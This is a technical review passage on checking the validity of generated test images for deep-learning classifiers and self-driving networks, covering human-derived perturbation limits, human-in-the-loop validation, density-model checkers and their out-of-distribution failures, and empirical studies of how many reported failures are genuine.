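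*MultiTest* (2024) applies a similar relation to systems that combine a camera with LiDAR, a sensor that measures distance with laser pulses. After an object is inserted into a scene, the system's detections should equal its earlier detections plus the new object. As with steering angles, exact equality is too strict, because the box the system draws around an object can shift slightly and trigger a false positive in the test.

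The relation fails if the new object hides an old one. If a van is inserted in front of a pedestrian and hides them, the correct answer should no longer include the pedestrian. In LiDAR data, the van should also block the laser pulses, so the tool has to delete the points behind it. Keeping objects apart avoids the problem, but then the tests contain no new partly hidden objects, which are plausibly among the harder cases for a detector. To remove a labelled object, the tool must invent whatever stood behind it.

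### Small steps add up

The usual safeguard for classifiers is to limit the pixel distance between the original and changed inputs, but a generator can exceed this limit by changing its own outputs again.

*DeepHunter* (2018) describes a fuzzing tool with eight kinds of change. Four alter pixel values (contrast, brightness, blur and noise) and four move pixels (shifting, scaling, shearing and rotation). The tool relies on the assumption that, with suitable settings, an image means the same to a person after one change, but repeated changes can still alter the meaning. Twelve rotations of 15 degrees turn a 6 into a 9, although each rotation alone looks harmless. Ten steps that each alter a pixel by at most 0.05 can move it by 0.5, half the way from black to white.

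A tool can limit how far an image drifts from the original seed by measuring every image against that seed, as DLFuzz does. This is harder when the tool mixes several kinds of change, since there is no natural way to add the size of a 10-degree rotation to that of a slight blur. DeepTest's search for stacked changes had no such limit, and it produced 13% of the reported failures but 35% of the false positives.

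Pixel distance is also a poor guide to what people see. Shifting a digit sideways by a few pixels alters much of the image but leaves the digit the same, while filling in a small gap can turn a 3 into an 8. Hu, Salay and colleagues (2022) point out in *If a Human Can See It, So Should Your System* that brightening a photograph makes objects easier to see if the photograph is dark and harder to see if it is already bright.

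### Limits taken from human experiments

Hu and colleagues replaced the hand-picked threshold with a measurement of how much change people can tolerate. If a change doesn't affect people's decisions, they require that it not affect the network's either.

They measured the size of a change with visual information fidelity (VIF), a score that estimates how much of the visual information in the original survives in the altered image. A score of 1 means no loss, and scores above 1 mean that the change improved the image. They define visual change as

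Δ = 1 − VIF

and set Δ to 0 if the change improved the image or if another measure indicates that people could not see it. VIF suits changes that weaken the signal or add noise, such as blur, frost and lower contrast. It doesn't apply to rotation, so it can't settle the case of the 6 and the 9.

To estimate the limits, Hu and colleagues ran experiments with about 2,000 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk:

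1. They took photographs from ImageNet and applied eight kinds of change at random strengths, with 1,000 pairs of original and changed images for each kind.
2. Each person saw an image for 200 milliseconds, followed by a noise pattern, and chose "car" or "not car". Five people judged each image, and nobody saw two versions of the same photograph.
3. They sorted the pairs by Δ, divided them into intervals and smoothed the results.
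4. For each kind of change, they used a statistical test to find the value of Δ at which people's accuracy fell significantly below their accuracy on the originals.

They estimated a separate limit for consistency, which is how often people give the changed image the same answer as the original. The baseline was the 5% of pairs with the smallest changes. They also repeated the experiment for four kinds of change on CIFAR-10. The table gives the limits on Δ for three of them.

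| Change | ImageNet, accuracy | ImageNet, consistency | CIFAR-10, accuracy | CIFAR-10, consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frost | 0.84 | 0.91 | 0.61 | 0.61 |
| JPEG compression | 0.94 | 0.94 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Contrast | 0.77 | 0.28 | 0.63 | 0.86 |

Some of these limits are very high. For defocus blur on ImageNet, the accuracy limit was 0.98, so people could still pick out cars after losing nearly all of the information that VIF measures. This is probably partly because the task is so coarse. People asked to name the make of the car would presumably have failed at much lower levels of blur. The statistical method may also raise the limits, because with fewer answers, accuracy must drop further before the test finds a significant difference.

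The JPEG figures show that limits from one dataset don't carry over to another, and Hu and colleagues say testers should not reuse them across datasets. The limits seem fairly stable within ImageNet. When Hu and colleagues repeated the analysis on random subsets containing 60% of the images, the curves did not change significantly.

On average, people are about as accurate on images changed within the limits as on the originals, but some individual images may still be unreadable. Hu and colleagues therefore compare a network's accuracy on a large sample of changed images with its accuracy on the originals, rather than treating each wrong answer as a fault. None of the 13 networks they tested met the requirements with 95% confidence, although some came very close. ResNet50, a widely used image classifier, scored 99.53% on the original photographs and 99.08% on photographs with added noise.

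They also compared their limits with ImageNet-C, a benchmark of photographs altered at five preset strengths. For brightness, the benchmark goes beyond what people can tolerate, so some failures on it may be weak evidence of a fault in the network. For noise, blur and frost, it stops short of the human limit and could miss real failures.

### Asking people only about doubtful pairs

A tester who needs a verdict on each image can't rely on an average. HiL-TV, the tool that Ghobari and colleagues developed with their industry partner SmartInside AI, gives a verdict on each pair of original and changed images and consults a person when it is unsure. Of its 13 image-comparison metrics, nine work on pixel values, including VIF, and four use the internal features of trained networks. The procedure is:

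1. People label a starting set of pairs as valid or invalid.
2. A small classifier, such as a random forest (a collection of decision trees that vote), learns to predict these labels from the 13 metrics.
3. The classifier judges all the remaining pairs. The tool accepts each verdict whose confidence reaches a threshold α.
4. The tool picks a random batch of the doubtful pairs and asks a person to label them.
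5. The classifier retrains on everything labelled so far, and steps 3 to 5 repeat until no pairs remain.

The classifier sees the metrics and not the images, partly because it has to retrain quickly while a person waits.

Ghobari and colleagues tested HiL-TV on two datasets. For the industrial one, SmartInside AI took 847 photographs of power equipment in South Korea and used a diffusion model to add rain, fog and snow at three intensities each, producing 7,623 changed images. Two trained labellers looked for distortion, missing equipment and invented objects. Experts at the company then checked whether the images that passed still showed the same defects, such as a cracked insulator, so a valid image also had to keep its original label. Ghobari and colleagues discarded the pairs on which the labellers disagreed, leaving 6,493, of which only 54.2% were valid and therefore usable for testing.

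The public dataset consists of 1,574 pairs of original and changed images from Hu and colleagues' CIFAR-10 experiment. A pair is valid if most people gave the changed image the same label, "car" or "not car", as the original. By this standard, 80.7% of pairs were valid. The standard is weak because a ship blurred beyond recognition still passes if people answer "not car".

Ghobari and colleagues tried 720 configurations on each dataset. The table shows the least human labelling that reached each level of accuracy. The last column, calculated from their figures, gives the error rate on only the pairs that the classifier judged, because pairs labelled by people count as correct.

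| Dataset | Overall accuracy | Share labelled by people | Errors among the classifier's verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power grid | 96% | 19.5% | about 5% |
| Power grid | 99% | 43.0% | about 2% |
| Public | 96% | 48.8% | about 8% |
| Public | 99% | 82.1% | about 6% |

HiL-TV did well on the power-grid data. SmartInside AI was willing to label up to 40% of pairs for 96% accuracy and up to 60% for 99%, and HiL-TV met both limits. It met neither on the public dataset, where labeling 48.8% of the pairs by hand and accepting the rest unchecked would already give about 90% accuracy.

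The tool would probably be less accurate in real use. Ghobari and colleagues simulated the person in step 4 by looking up the correct label, so this person never made a mistake. They had also removed the pairs on which their two labellers disagreed, roughly 13% of the industrial images, and the tool would be likely to send pairs like these to a person.

HiL-TV still did better than simpler checks. With the same amount of labelling, a classifier using all 13 metrics was on average 4.6% more accurate than a threshold on VIF alone, and 15% more accurate than a threshold on a VAE's reconstruction error. Asking humans about doubtful pairs added another 7.5%. On the power-grid images, VIF had a correlation of 0.70 with validity, compared with only 0.02 for the VAE's error. Ghobari and colleagues attribute the VAE's weak result to its architecture, which they did not adapt to these images. On the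 public dataset, no metric had a correlation stronger than 0.28 in either direction, which helps explain why the tool needed so much human labelling there.

### Vision-language models as judges

HiL-TV needs human labels for every new dataset, which might be avoided by using a vision-language model, a model that answers written questions about images. A tester could check validity and label preservation together by asking the model which digit, if any, an image shows, whereas the 13 metrics can only indicate how much the image has changed.

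Such a judge would need to be tested against people's judgments. Overall agreement would be misleading, because a judge that accepted every pair in the public dataset would agree with people 80.7% of the time. Agreement on the doubtful pairs matters more, since simple metrics can already handle many of the easy ones. The judge might also make the same mistakes as the network under test. If both read a blurred 3 as an 8, the judge would reject a valid test and hide a true failure.

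## Checking inputs against a model of the training data

A checker built on a density model can check a generated image without the seed or a person. Testers train a generative model on the training images of the network under test, and the model scores how well each new image fits them. The checker rejects an image if its score falls on the wrong side of a threshold. The results therefore depend on how the model computes the score and how testers choose the threshold.

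### Scoring an image with a VAE

The ideal score would be p(x), the probability density of the image x under the training distribution. A VAE can't compute p(x) exactly, because that would mean adding up the contributions of every possible latent vector. Training instead raises a lower bound on its logarithm. An and Cho (2015), in *Variational Autoencoder based Anomaly Detection using Reconstruction Probability*, give the bound as

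log p(x) ≥ E[log p(x | z)] − KL(q(z | x) ‖ p(z))

Here z is a latent vector, q(z | x) is the distribution of vectors that the encoder assigns to x, and p(x | z) is the decoder's distribution over images given z. E is the average over vectors from q(z | x), so the first term measures how well the VAE rebuilds the image. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two distributions match and grows as they become more different. The KL term keeps the encoder's vectors close to the bell-shaped distribution p(z).

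An and Cho use only the first term as their score, and call it the reconstruction probability. Computing it for one image takes four steps:

1. The encoder outputs a mean and a variance for each number in the latent vector.
2. The program draws several random vectors from that distribution.
3. For each vector, the decoder outputs a mean and a variance for every pixel.
4. The program calculates how probable the original image is under each set of means and variances, and averages the results.

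A low average marks the image as an anomaly.

Simpler checkers use the reconstruction error, usually the average squared difference between an image and its reconstruction. The reconstruction probability also accounts for the decoder's predicted variance at each pixel. Suppose a pixel differs from the decoder's mean by 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1. If the decoder's standard deviation for that pixel is 0.05, the difference lowers the log-density by 0.2² / (2 × 0.05²) = 8. If the standard deviation is 0.3, the reduction is only about 0.2. A grey mark in the corner of a digit image, where the training images are nearly always black, therefore lowers the log-density far more than the same difference at the edge of a pen stroke.

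An and Cho argue that it is easier to set a threshold on a probability than on an error, because a probability of 1% means the same thing for any data. This doesn't hold for images, because the decoder's output for a shade of grey is a density, not a probability. With a standard deviation of 0.05, the density at the mean is about 8, while a probability can't exceed 1. The scale of the score depends on the data and on the VAE, so testers still have to find a threshold by experiment.

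### Calibrating against a second dataset

Dola and colleagues find the threshold with a second dataset that stands in for invalid inputs. It must have the same image size as the training data and contain different kinds of object. For MNIST digits they chose FashionMNIST, a set of greyscale pictures of clothing. For SVHN house numbers they chose CIFAR-10. The procedure is:

1. Train the VAE on the training set of the network under test.
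2. Compute the reconstruction probability of the test images from both the valid and the "invalid" dataset.
3. Try a range of thresholds, and keep the one with the highest F-measure.
4. Reject any generated image that scores below this threshold.

The F-measure combines precision P, the share of rejected images that really come from the invalid dataset, and recall R, the share of the invalid dataset that the checker rejects:

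F = 2PR / (P + R)

It is high only when both are high. For SVHN, Dola and colleagues also used the F-measure to choose among several VAE designs.

They then repeated the procedure with PixelCNN++ in place of the VAE. Salimans, Karpathy and colleagues (2017), in *PixelCNN++*, describe a model that computes the probability of an image explicitly, as a product over its pixels:

p(x) = p(x₁) × p(x₂ | x₁) × p(x₃ | x₁, x₂) × …

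The network predicts each pixel from the pixels above it and to its left. The original PixelCNN predicted a separate probability for each of the 256 possible shades, so a shade that never occurred in training would get a probability of zero even if similar shades were common. A checker built on that model could reject an image because of one unfamiliar shade. Salimans and colleagues replaced the 256 separate probabilities with a mixture of about five smooth curves, which gives similar shades similar probabilities.

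PixelCNN++ multiplies the conditional probabilities of an image's pixels, so small changes to many pixels can greatly reduce the probability of the whole image. Suppose it gives each background pixel of a digit image a probability of 0.99 when it is black and 0.01 when it is slightly grey. If a generator makes 500 background pixels slightly grey, the probability of the image falls by a factor of roughly 10^1000, although anyone can still read the digit. This is probably why PixelCNN++ rejected every MNIST image from DLFuzz, which adds faint noise. It accepted all the MNIST images that DeepXplore made by darkening small squares, which leaves a black background unchanged.

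The table gives the errors that Dola and colleagues measured on the calibration data. If the percentages are read as shares of the valid and invalid test sets, they reproduce the paper's F-measures.

| Valid data | "Invalid" data | Model | F-measure | Valid images rejected | Invalid images accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | FashionMNIST | VAE | 0.99 | 0.3% | 1.42% |
| MNIST | FashionMNIST | PixelCNN++ | 0.99 | 0.14% | 0.56% |
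| SVHN | CIFAR-10 | VAE | 0.94 | 2.4% | 6.19% |
| SVHN | CIFAR-10 | PixelCNN++ | 0.92 | 2% | 10.66% |

The MNIST checkers make very few errors. The SVHN checkers make more, and PixelCNN++ accepted more than a tenth of the CIFAR-10 photographs as house numbers. Some of these errors may come from SVHN itself. *The SVHN Dataset Is Deceptive for Probabilistic Generative Models* (2023) traces misleading results to a mismatch between the dataset's training and test images, and Dola and colleagues trained their checkers on the training images and calibrated them on the test images.

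### What the error rates mean for 1,000 failures

Suppose a generator reports 1,000 failures on a house-number classifier, and the VAE checker accepts 700 of the images. If v is the number of valid images, the calibration errors imply

0.976v + 0.0619 × (1,000 − v) = 700

which gives v ≈ 698. The checker would have wrongly rejected about 17 valid images and wrongly accepted about 19 invalid ones, so the errors almost cancel out and the raw count looks excellent.

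This calculation assumes that the valid images among the 1,000 resemble ordinary SVHN images and that the invalid ones resemble CIFAR-10 photographs. Images from a test generator usually resemble neither. They are house numbers with altered pixels, odd colours or warped shapes, and the calibration gives no error rate for such images.

Dola and colleagues' results show that a checker's error rate can be much higher on generated images than in calibration. If both MNIST checkers had kept their calibration error rates, they would have disagreed on at most about 2% of generated images (1.42% plus 0.56%, if every image were invalid). But on DLFuzz's images for one MNIST classifier, the VAE rejected less than 1% and PixelCNN++ rejected all of them. At least one checker must have been wrong about nearly half of these images or more, even though both had an F-measure of 0.99.

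A tester can get a better estimate by asking people to label a sample of the generated images. Suppose the checker accepts 700 images and rejects 300, and people can read 90 out of a sample of 100 accepted images and 40 out of a sample of 100 rejected ones. The estimated number of readable images is 700 × 0.9 + 300 × 0.4 = 750, including 120 that the checker rejected. This takes 200 labels and no second dataset. It measures whether people can recognise the images, which is often what testers want to know, rather than whether the images fit the training distribution.

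### Is another dataset a fair stand-in?

The second dataset also affects the threshold directly. Riccio and Tonella call the choice of this dataset critical, and warn that one that overlaps with the training data will cause many false alarms. If a tester calibrated a digit checker against handwritten letters, the letter O would score much like a zero, and a threshold high enough to reject the letters would also reject many digits.

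Ahmed and Courville (2020), in *Detecting Semantic Anomalies*, object more generally to evaluating detectors by treating another dataset as the out-of-distribution class, which had become standard. They show that very simple methods do reasonably well on this task. Differences in colour, texture or image collection are often enough to tell two datasets apart, so a detector can score well without being sensitive to what the images show. The datasets can also overlap in content. Tiny ImageNet, which is often used as out-of-distribution data for detectors trained on CIFAR-10, contains dogs, cats, frogs and birds, as CIFAR-10 does.

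"Detecting Semantic Anomalies" argues that what counts as an anomaly depends on the task. A kitchen with a bed in it is an anomaly for a system that classifies rooms, but a system that recognises beds should still recognise this one. The paper argues that detectors should flag changes in meaning, such as an unknown species, while classifiers should cope with irrelevant changes, such as a different camera. For evaluation, it recommends leaving one class of a dataset out of training and checking whether the detector flags it. Its harder tests use closely related classes from ImageNet, such as six kinds of spider.

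An and Cho had already tested their score in this way. They trained a VAE on nine of the ten MNIST digits, treated the remaining digit as the anomaly, and repeated this for every digit. They report that the reconstruction probability did better than the reconstruction error of ordinary autoencoders, both on these data and on records of network intrusions.

How much Ahmed and Courville's objection about irrelevant changes matters depends on how the tester defines validity. If a valid input must fit the training distribution, rejecting a legible digit on a grey background is correct, and the objection doesn't apply. If the tester uses the checker to save the effort of asking people, the objection applies fully. But a missing class isn't ideal for calibrating a checker of generated tests either, because most invalid test images are damaged versions of known classes, not clear examples of new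 ones.

### Choosing an acceptable false-alarm rate

Stocco, Calzana and colleagues (2019), in *Misbehaviour Prediction for Autonomous Driving Systems*, set a threshold without any invalid data. Their tool, SelfOracle, monitors the camera of a self-driving car and should raise an alarm before the car crashes or leaves the road. They developed it in a driving simulator:

1. They recorded camera images during normal driving and trained an autoencoder on them.
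2. They computed the reconstruction error of each image, the mean squared difference over all pixels and colours.
3. They fitted a Gamma distribution to these errors. This is a family of curves for positive quantities, usually with a longer tail on the right. It suits the sum of many squared pixel errors, at least approximately.
4. They chose an acceptable false-alarm rate ε and set the threshold θ so that the fitted distribution exceeds it with probability ε.

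The threshold is θ = F⁻¹(1 − ε), where F is the cumulative distribution function of the fitted curve. With ε = 1%, about 10 in every 1,000 normal images should score above θ. During a drive, SelfOracle averages the errors of recent images so that one odd frame doesn't cause an alarm.

With a VAE as the autoencoder and DAVE-2 as the steering network, SelfOracle's false-alarm rate was roughly as planned. False alarms occurred in 4.2% of the three-second windows of normal driving at ε = 5%, and in 0.3% at ε = 1%. Lowering ε also reduced the share of failures that SelfOracle warned of in time, from 76% at ε = 5% to 55% at ε = 1% in simulated darkness, rain, snow and fog. Stocco and colleagues had suggested rates as low as 0.01% when describing the method, but found that below 1% the tool caught almost nothing.

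In a validity checker, ε sets the share of normal inputs that are rejected but does not limit the share of invalid inputs that are accepted. Lowering ε to keep more valid tests also lets through more invalid ones. The method also depends on the errors following a Gamma distribution. *Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) criticises many detectors for assuming that scores have a single peak and a quickly fading tail, as a Gamma distribution does. If the training data mixed bright daytime images with dark night-time ones, the errors could have two peaks, and a threshold from one fitted curve might then reject a share of normal inputs far from ε.

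### When unfamiliar images score higher

All of these checkers rely on unfamiliar images scoring worse than familiar ones. In *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018) found that unfamiliar images can score better. Most of their experiments used Glow, a flow-based model that can compute an exact density because it converts images into latent vectors with a reversible function. They measured density in bits per dimension, which is the negative base-2 logarithm of the density, divided by the number of pixel values in the image. A lower figure means a higher density.

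| Glow trained on | Its own test images | Unfamiliar images |
|---|---|---|
| FashionMNIST | 2.958 | 1.833 (MNIST) |
| CIFAR-10 | 3.464 | 2.389 (SVHN) |

A Glow model trained only on CIFAR-10, which contains pictures of animals and vehicles, assigned much higher probability density to pictures of house numbers than to new CIFAR-10 images. The gap was 1.075 bits per value, and each image has 3,072 values, so the typical difference in density is a factor of about 2^3300. The whole distribution of scores was shifted, so a few strange images can't explain the result. PixelCNN and a VAE behaved in the same way. Averaging five separately trained Glow models made almost no difference.

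The effect runs in only one direction. A model trained on SVHN does not assign higher density to CIFAR-10 images, which is why Dola and colleagues trained on MNIST and SVHN rather than CIFAR-10. They calibrated with MNIST against FashionMNIST and SVHN against CIFAR-10, the same pairs as in the table with the roles reversed. The low calibration errors therefore come from the direction in which density works. A generator can easily produce images plainer than the training data, for example by blurring or reducing contrast, and the calibration does not test the checker on those.

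Nalisnick and colleagues found that Glow gave its highest densities to images of a single colour, with 0.589 bits per dimension for the model trained on CIFAR-10. A checker that rejects only low densities would therefore accept a blank square. Dola and colleagues' VAE uses the reconstruction probability instead of the full density, but a blank square is presumably easy to reconstruct too.

### Why this happens

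Nalisnick and colleagues trace the effect mainly to the spread of the data. CIFAR-10 and SVHN have similar average pixel values, but SVHN's values vary less, so in their phrase it "sits inside of" CIFAR-10. If two datasets have the same mean, the average log-density of unfamiliar data q exceeds that of the training data p* by approximately

½ Tr[ H (Σ_q − Σ_p*) ]

where H is the curvature of the model's log-density, the Σ are the covariance matrices of the two datasets, and Tr sums the diagonal of a matrix. Near a peak the curvature is negative, so data with a smaller spread gives a positive result. For a simplified version of Glow they showed that this expression favours SVHN whatever the model's parameters are. They admit that the approximation is crude, but it made a successful prediction: moving the pixels of either dataset towards mid-grey raised its density.

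A bell curve gives a simpler version of the argument. Suppose the training data follow a standard bell curve and a perfect model reproduces it. Under that model, data from a curve with the same mean and half the standard deviation have a higher average log-density than the training data, by ½ × (1 − 0.25) = 0.375. Over 3,072 independent dimensions, the difference grows to 1,152. Better training would not remove the effect, because the model is already perfect.

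Information theory offers a related explanation in terms of the typical set, the region where nearly all samples from a distribution fall. In high dimensions, this region can be far from the point of highest density. For example, nearly all random vectors from a standard normal distribution in 3,072 dimensions have a length close to 55, even though the density is highest at the centre, where the length is zero. Similarly, a blank image has very high density, but a camera pointed at animals and vehicles will hardly ever produce one.

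The explanations based on low-level features and image complexity concern what the density measures. A smooth image is simple, and each pixel is easy to predict from its neighbours, whatever the image shows. Salimans and colleagues found direct evidence that neighbouring pixels account for most of the score. When they restricted PixelCNN++ to a window of 11 by 5 pixels above the current pixel and 5 to its left, it still reached 3.11 bits per value on CIFAR-10 (lower is better), compared with 2.92 for the full model and 3.14 for the original PixelCNN. Models with small windows scored almost as well as the full model but produced images with no overall structure, so an image can have a high density without depicting anything.

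### Repairs to the density score

Researchers have proposed several corrections, each aimed at one of these explanations:

- *Typicality tests* reject an input if its density is unusually high as well as if it is unusually low. This deals with blank images, but an unfamiliar image whose density happens to be ordinary still passes.
- *Complexity corrections* compress the image with a standard compression program and compare the compressed size with the number of bits that the model needs. A simple image then gets no credit for being simple.
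- *Likelihood ratios* use a second model, trained on perturbed copies of the training images, as a measure of background statistics. The score is log p(x) − log p_background(x), which should leave the part of the density that depends on content.
- *Likelihood regret* applies to VAEs. The program adjusts the encoder's distribution to suit the single image under test and measures how much the lower bound improves. A large improvement suggests that the encoder had not learned to handle such images. The cost is a small optimisation for every input.

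The likelihood ratio depends heavily on the choice of perturbation. *Robust Out-of-Distribution Detection on Deep Probabilistic Generative Models* (2021) compares several choices for models trained on CIFAR-10, using SVHN images at different brightness levels as the unfamiliar data. The measure is AUROC, the probability that a random unfamiliar image gets a more suspicious score than a random familiar one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

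| Perturbation for the background model | 0.2 × brightness | Normal brightness | 1.8 × brightness |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVD blurring | 0.296 | 0.913 | 0.749 |
| DCT blurring | 0.653 | 0.938 | 0.886 |
| Gaussian blurring | 0.995 | 0.947 | 0.312 |
| Random changes | 0.004 | 0.050 | 0.457 |

At normal brightness, all three kinds of blurring work well, while random changes rank the images almost exactly backwards. Brightening the images makes the ratio with Gaussian blurring worse than random guessing. This is a serious problem for test generation, because brightness is one of the first things that tools such as DeepXplore and DeepTest change in an image. It would also affect generators that include the score in their search objective, since the search could settle on images whose scores are too high.

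### Detectors from 2025 and 2026

Many detectors use the classifier itself instead of a generative model. Some measure how far an input's internal features are from those of the training images, and others treat low confidence as a sign of unfamiliar data. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, argue that both approaches are misconceived, because a classifier learns only what it needs to separate its own classes. They trained a network on aeroplanes, cats and trucks and tested it on dogs. Its features for dogs and cats overlapped so much that a standard feature-distance method had an AUROC of 0.537.

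Li and colleagues trained a simple classifier on the features of ImageNet networks to separate familiar from unfamiliar images, using labelled examples of both. It still made many errors on the harder datasets, so the features did not contain enough information, and more data about the unfamiliar images would not fully solve the problem. Keeping only the most useful feature directions raised the AUROC of the feature-distance method by more than 10 percentage points on average, but these directions differed for each unfamiliar dataset.

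Li and colleagues' criticism of confidence scores applies directly to testing. A genuine but ambiguous digit gets a low confidence score, so a confidence-based checker would reject a valid and probably useful test. A meaningless image that the network classifies with high confidence would pass. The checker would also share the blind spots of the network under test. Li and colleagues find that flow-based and diffusion models have fundamental limitations too, so they don't recommend density models as the alternative.

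Much of the other recent work still uses a generative model but no longer relies on density as the only score. The noise that a diffusion model predicts for an image is closely related to the gradient of the log-density, the direction in which the image would become more probable. *Geometry over Density* (2026) is based on the idea that these directions are accurate for familiar images and unreliable for unfamiliar ones, because the model never trained on anything similar. It also aims to work from a few examples. According to the paper, traditional detectors need 50,000 to 200,000 training images for each new domain, far more than the 847 photographs that the power-grid company in Ghobari and colleagues' study had.

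Other methods differ in what they extract from the diffusion model. *EigenScore* (2025) uses covariance, *SCOPED* (2025) combines the gradient with the curvature, and *DUO* (2026) takes two readouts from the same model. *Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection* follows several statistics along the path from image to noise to describe how an input differs from the training data, as well as whether it does.

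*Out-of-Distribution Detection in Molecular Complexes via Diffusion Models for Irregular Graphs* (2025) tests whether such additions help, using protein structures instead of images. The density alone ranked unfamiliar protein families in the right order on eight of nine datasets, but the scores of individual familiar and unfamiliar examples overlapped too much to separate them reliably. Adding features of the path that each example takes through the diffusion model significantly improved detection and removed the bias towards simple inputs. This is encouraging, but images from a test generator may behave differently, especially if the generator searches for inputs that the checker accepts.

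*Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection* cites proofs that, without assumptions about the data, no training procedure can guarantee a good detector for every kind of unfamiliar input. A threshold that separates digits from clothing is therefore not guaranteed to work for warped digits, even if a better model produces the score. AUROC measures only how well a detector ranks inputs, so a tester who adopts one of the newer detectors still has to choose a threshold, preferably using generated images that people have labelled.

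## How many reported failures survive a validity check

Two studies have measured how much of the output of existing generators is valid. Dola and colleagues used only density models. Riccio and Tonella used automated checkers and human assessors, and also checked whether each valid image still matched its seed's label.

### Three pixel-level generators

Dola and colleagues tested eight classifiers, four for MNIST digits and four for SVHN house numbers. The smallest had 52 neurons and the largest almost 29,000, and each classified at least 94% of the ordinary test images correctly. DeepXplore and DLFuzz started from 500 randomly chosen test images per dataset. DeepConcolic started from a single image and had up to 12 hours, as in its original evaluation.

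The VAE checker rejected 42% of the generated tests on average, but the rate depended heavily on the generator and on the kind of change. The table gives the share of tests that each checker rejected for the four MNIST classifiers.

| Generator and change | Rejected by the VAE | Rejected by PixelCNN++ |
|---|---|---|
| DeepXplore, occlusion | over 90% for every classifier | a high share |
| DeepXplore, light | 94% and 63% for two classifiers, under 1% for the others | a high share |
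| DeepXplore, blackout | under 1% | none |
| DLFuzz | 36% to 46% for three classifiers, under 1% for the fourth | all |
| DeepConcolic | all | all |

On SVHN, whose images have coloured backgrounds, the VAE rejected more of the blackout and occlusion images than of the light images. The VAE rejected 9% to 20% of DLFuzz's images, while PixelCNN++ rejected more than 60%. Both checkers again rejected all of DeepConcolic's images.

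The choice of density model can reverse the ranking of the generators. On MNIST, the VAE rejected roughly 45% of DeepXplore's tests, averaged over the three kinds of change, and roughly 30% of DLFuzz's. PixelCNN++ rejected at most two thirds of DeepXplore's tests and all of DLFuzz's.

DeepConcolic's tests for each classifier were all generated from one seed, and the study did not check whether people could read them, so its result is less decisive than the agreement between the two models makes it look.

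Dola and colleagues also worry about how invalid tests affect developers. Someone has to inspect each failed test to decide whether it reveals a fault, and developers who keep finding meaningless images may stop using the tools.

### Invalid tests can inflate coverage

Many generators choose their tests partly to raise coverage, so Dola and colleagues compared the coverage of the valid and invalid tests. Besides neuron coverage, they used three finer criteria based on each neuron's range of outputs during training. The first divides the range into 100 slices and counts how many the tests reach. The second counts outputs above or below the range, and the third counts only those above it.

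Invalid tests matched or exceeded the coverage of valid tests in 72% of the comparisons. They raised total coverage by more than 10% in a quarter of the comparisons.

DeepConcolic inflates the 72%. The figure covers 96 comparisons, 32 for each of three generators (eight classifiers times four criteria). DeepConcolic had no valid tests, so its invalid tests automatically matched or exceeded them in all 32. By a count from the published tables, the same was true in 27 of 32 comparisons for DeepXplore and 11 of 32 for DLFuzz, or 59% for the two combined. The valid and invalid sets also differed in size, and a larger set usually covers more.

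A smaller comparison avoids the problem of size. For LeNet-1, which has 52 neurons, Dola and colleagues took the first 100 valid and the first 100 invalid tests from two generators:

- With DLFuzz, the valid tests activated 24 neurons and the invalid tests 23, and the invalid tests activated no neuron that the valid tests had missed.
- With DeepXplore, the valid tests activated 36 neurons and the invalid tests 35, but together they activated 42. The invalid tests therefore raised coverage from 69% to 81%.

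Neuron coverage counts valid and invalid tests equally. Criteria that count neuron outputs outside the training range favor invalid tests, because unfamiliar images are the obvious way to produce such outputs. For one MNIST classifier, DeepXplore's valid tests scored zero on the criterion for unusually high outputs, while its invalid tests scored 6.8%. Maximizing coverage can therefore lead a generator to produce invalid images.

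### Five generators judged by people

Riccio and Tonella compared DeepXplore, DLFuzz, SINVAD, Feature Perturbations and DeepJanus on MNIST, SVHN and ImageNet. They left DeepJanus out of the ImageNet test because they found no good model of ordinary photographs for it to alter. They ran each generator until it had produced 100 failures for each digit dataset or 20 for ImageNet, which gave 1,080 images in total. All the digit images started from the class "5" and all the ImageNet images from "pizza".

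They used one classifier per dataset and copied its weights between software frameworks so that every generator tested the same network. They also changed DeepXplore to look for errors in that network instead of disagreements among several networks.

Two of the 220 assessors judged each image, and all were workers with approval rates above 95%. Each survey included one trivially easy image, and Riccio and Tonella discarded the answers of anyone who got it wrong.

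The table's "checkers" column shows the share of images accepted by the VAE checker of Dola and colleagues and then by SelfOracle. The last column is an estimate, the product of the two columns before it.

| Dataset | Generator | Accepted by checkers | Valid according to people | Valid images that kept the label | Estimated true failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | DeepXplore | 35%, 35% | 81% | 92% | 75% |
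| MNIST | DLFuzz | 37%, 85% | 100% | 99% | 99% |
| MNIST | SINVAD | 97%, 100% | 100% | 58% | 58% |
| MNIST | Feature Perturbations | 90%, 100% | 99% | 54% | 53% |
| MNIST | DeepJanus | 97%, 100% | 100% | 93% | 93% |
| SVHN | DeepXplore | 51%, 99% | 77% | 79% | 61% |
| SVHN | DLFuzz | 100%, 100% | 96% | 50% | 48% |
| SVHN | SINVAD | 100%, 100% | 90% | 9% | 8% |
| SVHN | Feature Perturbations | 99%, 100% | 81% | 46% | 37% |
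| SVHN | DeepJanus | 0%, 1% | 61% | 9% | 5% |
| ImageNet | DeepXplore | 100%, 100% | 90% | 94% | 85% |
| ImageNet | DLFuzz | 100%, 100% | 100% | 95% | 95% |
| ImageNet | SINVAD | 100%, 100% | 60% | 83% | 50% |
| ImageNet | Feature Perturbations | 100%, 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

SINVAD's results on SVHN show most clearly why a validity check alone is not enough. Both checkers accepted every image and people judged 90% of them valid, but only 9% of the valid images still showed a 5. About 8 of SINVAD's 100 reported failures are therefore true failures. Across the five generators, an average of 38% of the valid SVHN images kept their label.

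### Why the failures disappear

The two latent-space generators, SINVAD and Feature Perturbations, lost most of their digit failures because the correct label changed. On MNIST, nearly all their images were readable digits, but more than 40% of these were no longer 5s. These generators alter an image until the network no longer classifies it as a 5, which can happen because the image has become a different digit.

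On ImageNet, 40% of SINVAD's images were invalid, but most of the valid ones still showed pizzas. Riccio and Tonella suggest that SINVAD does worse than Feature Perturbations because it doesn't keep the generative model's internal activations within the ranges seen in training.

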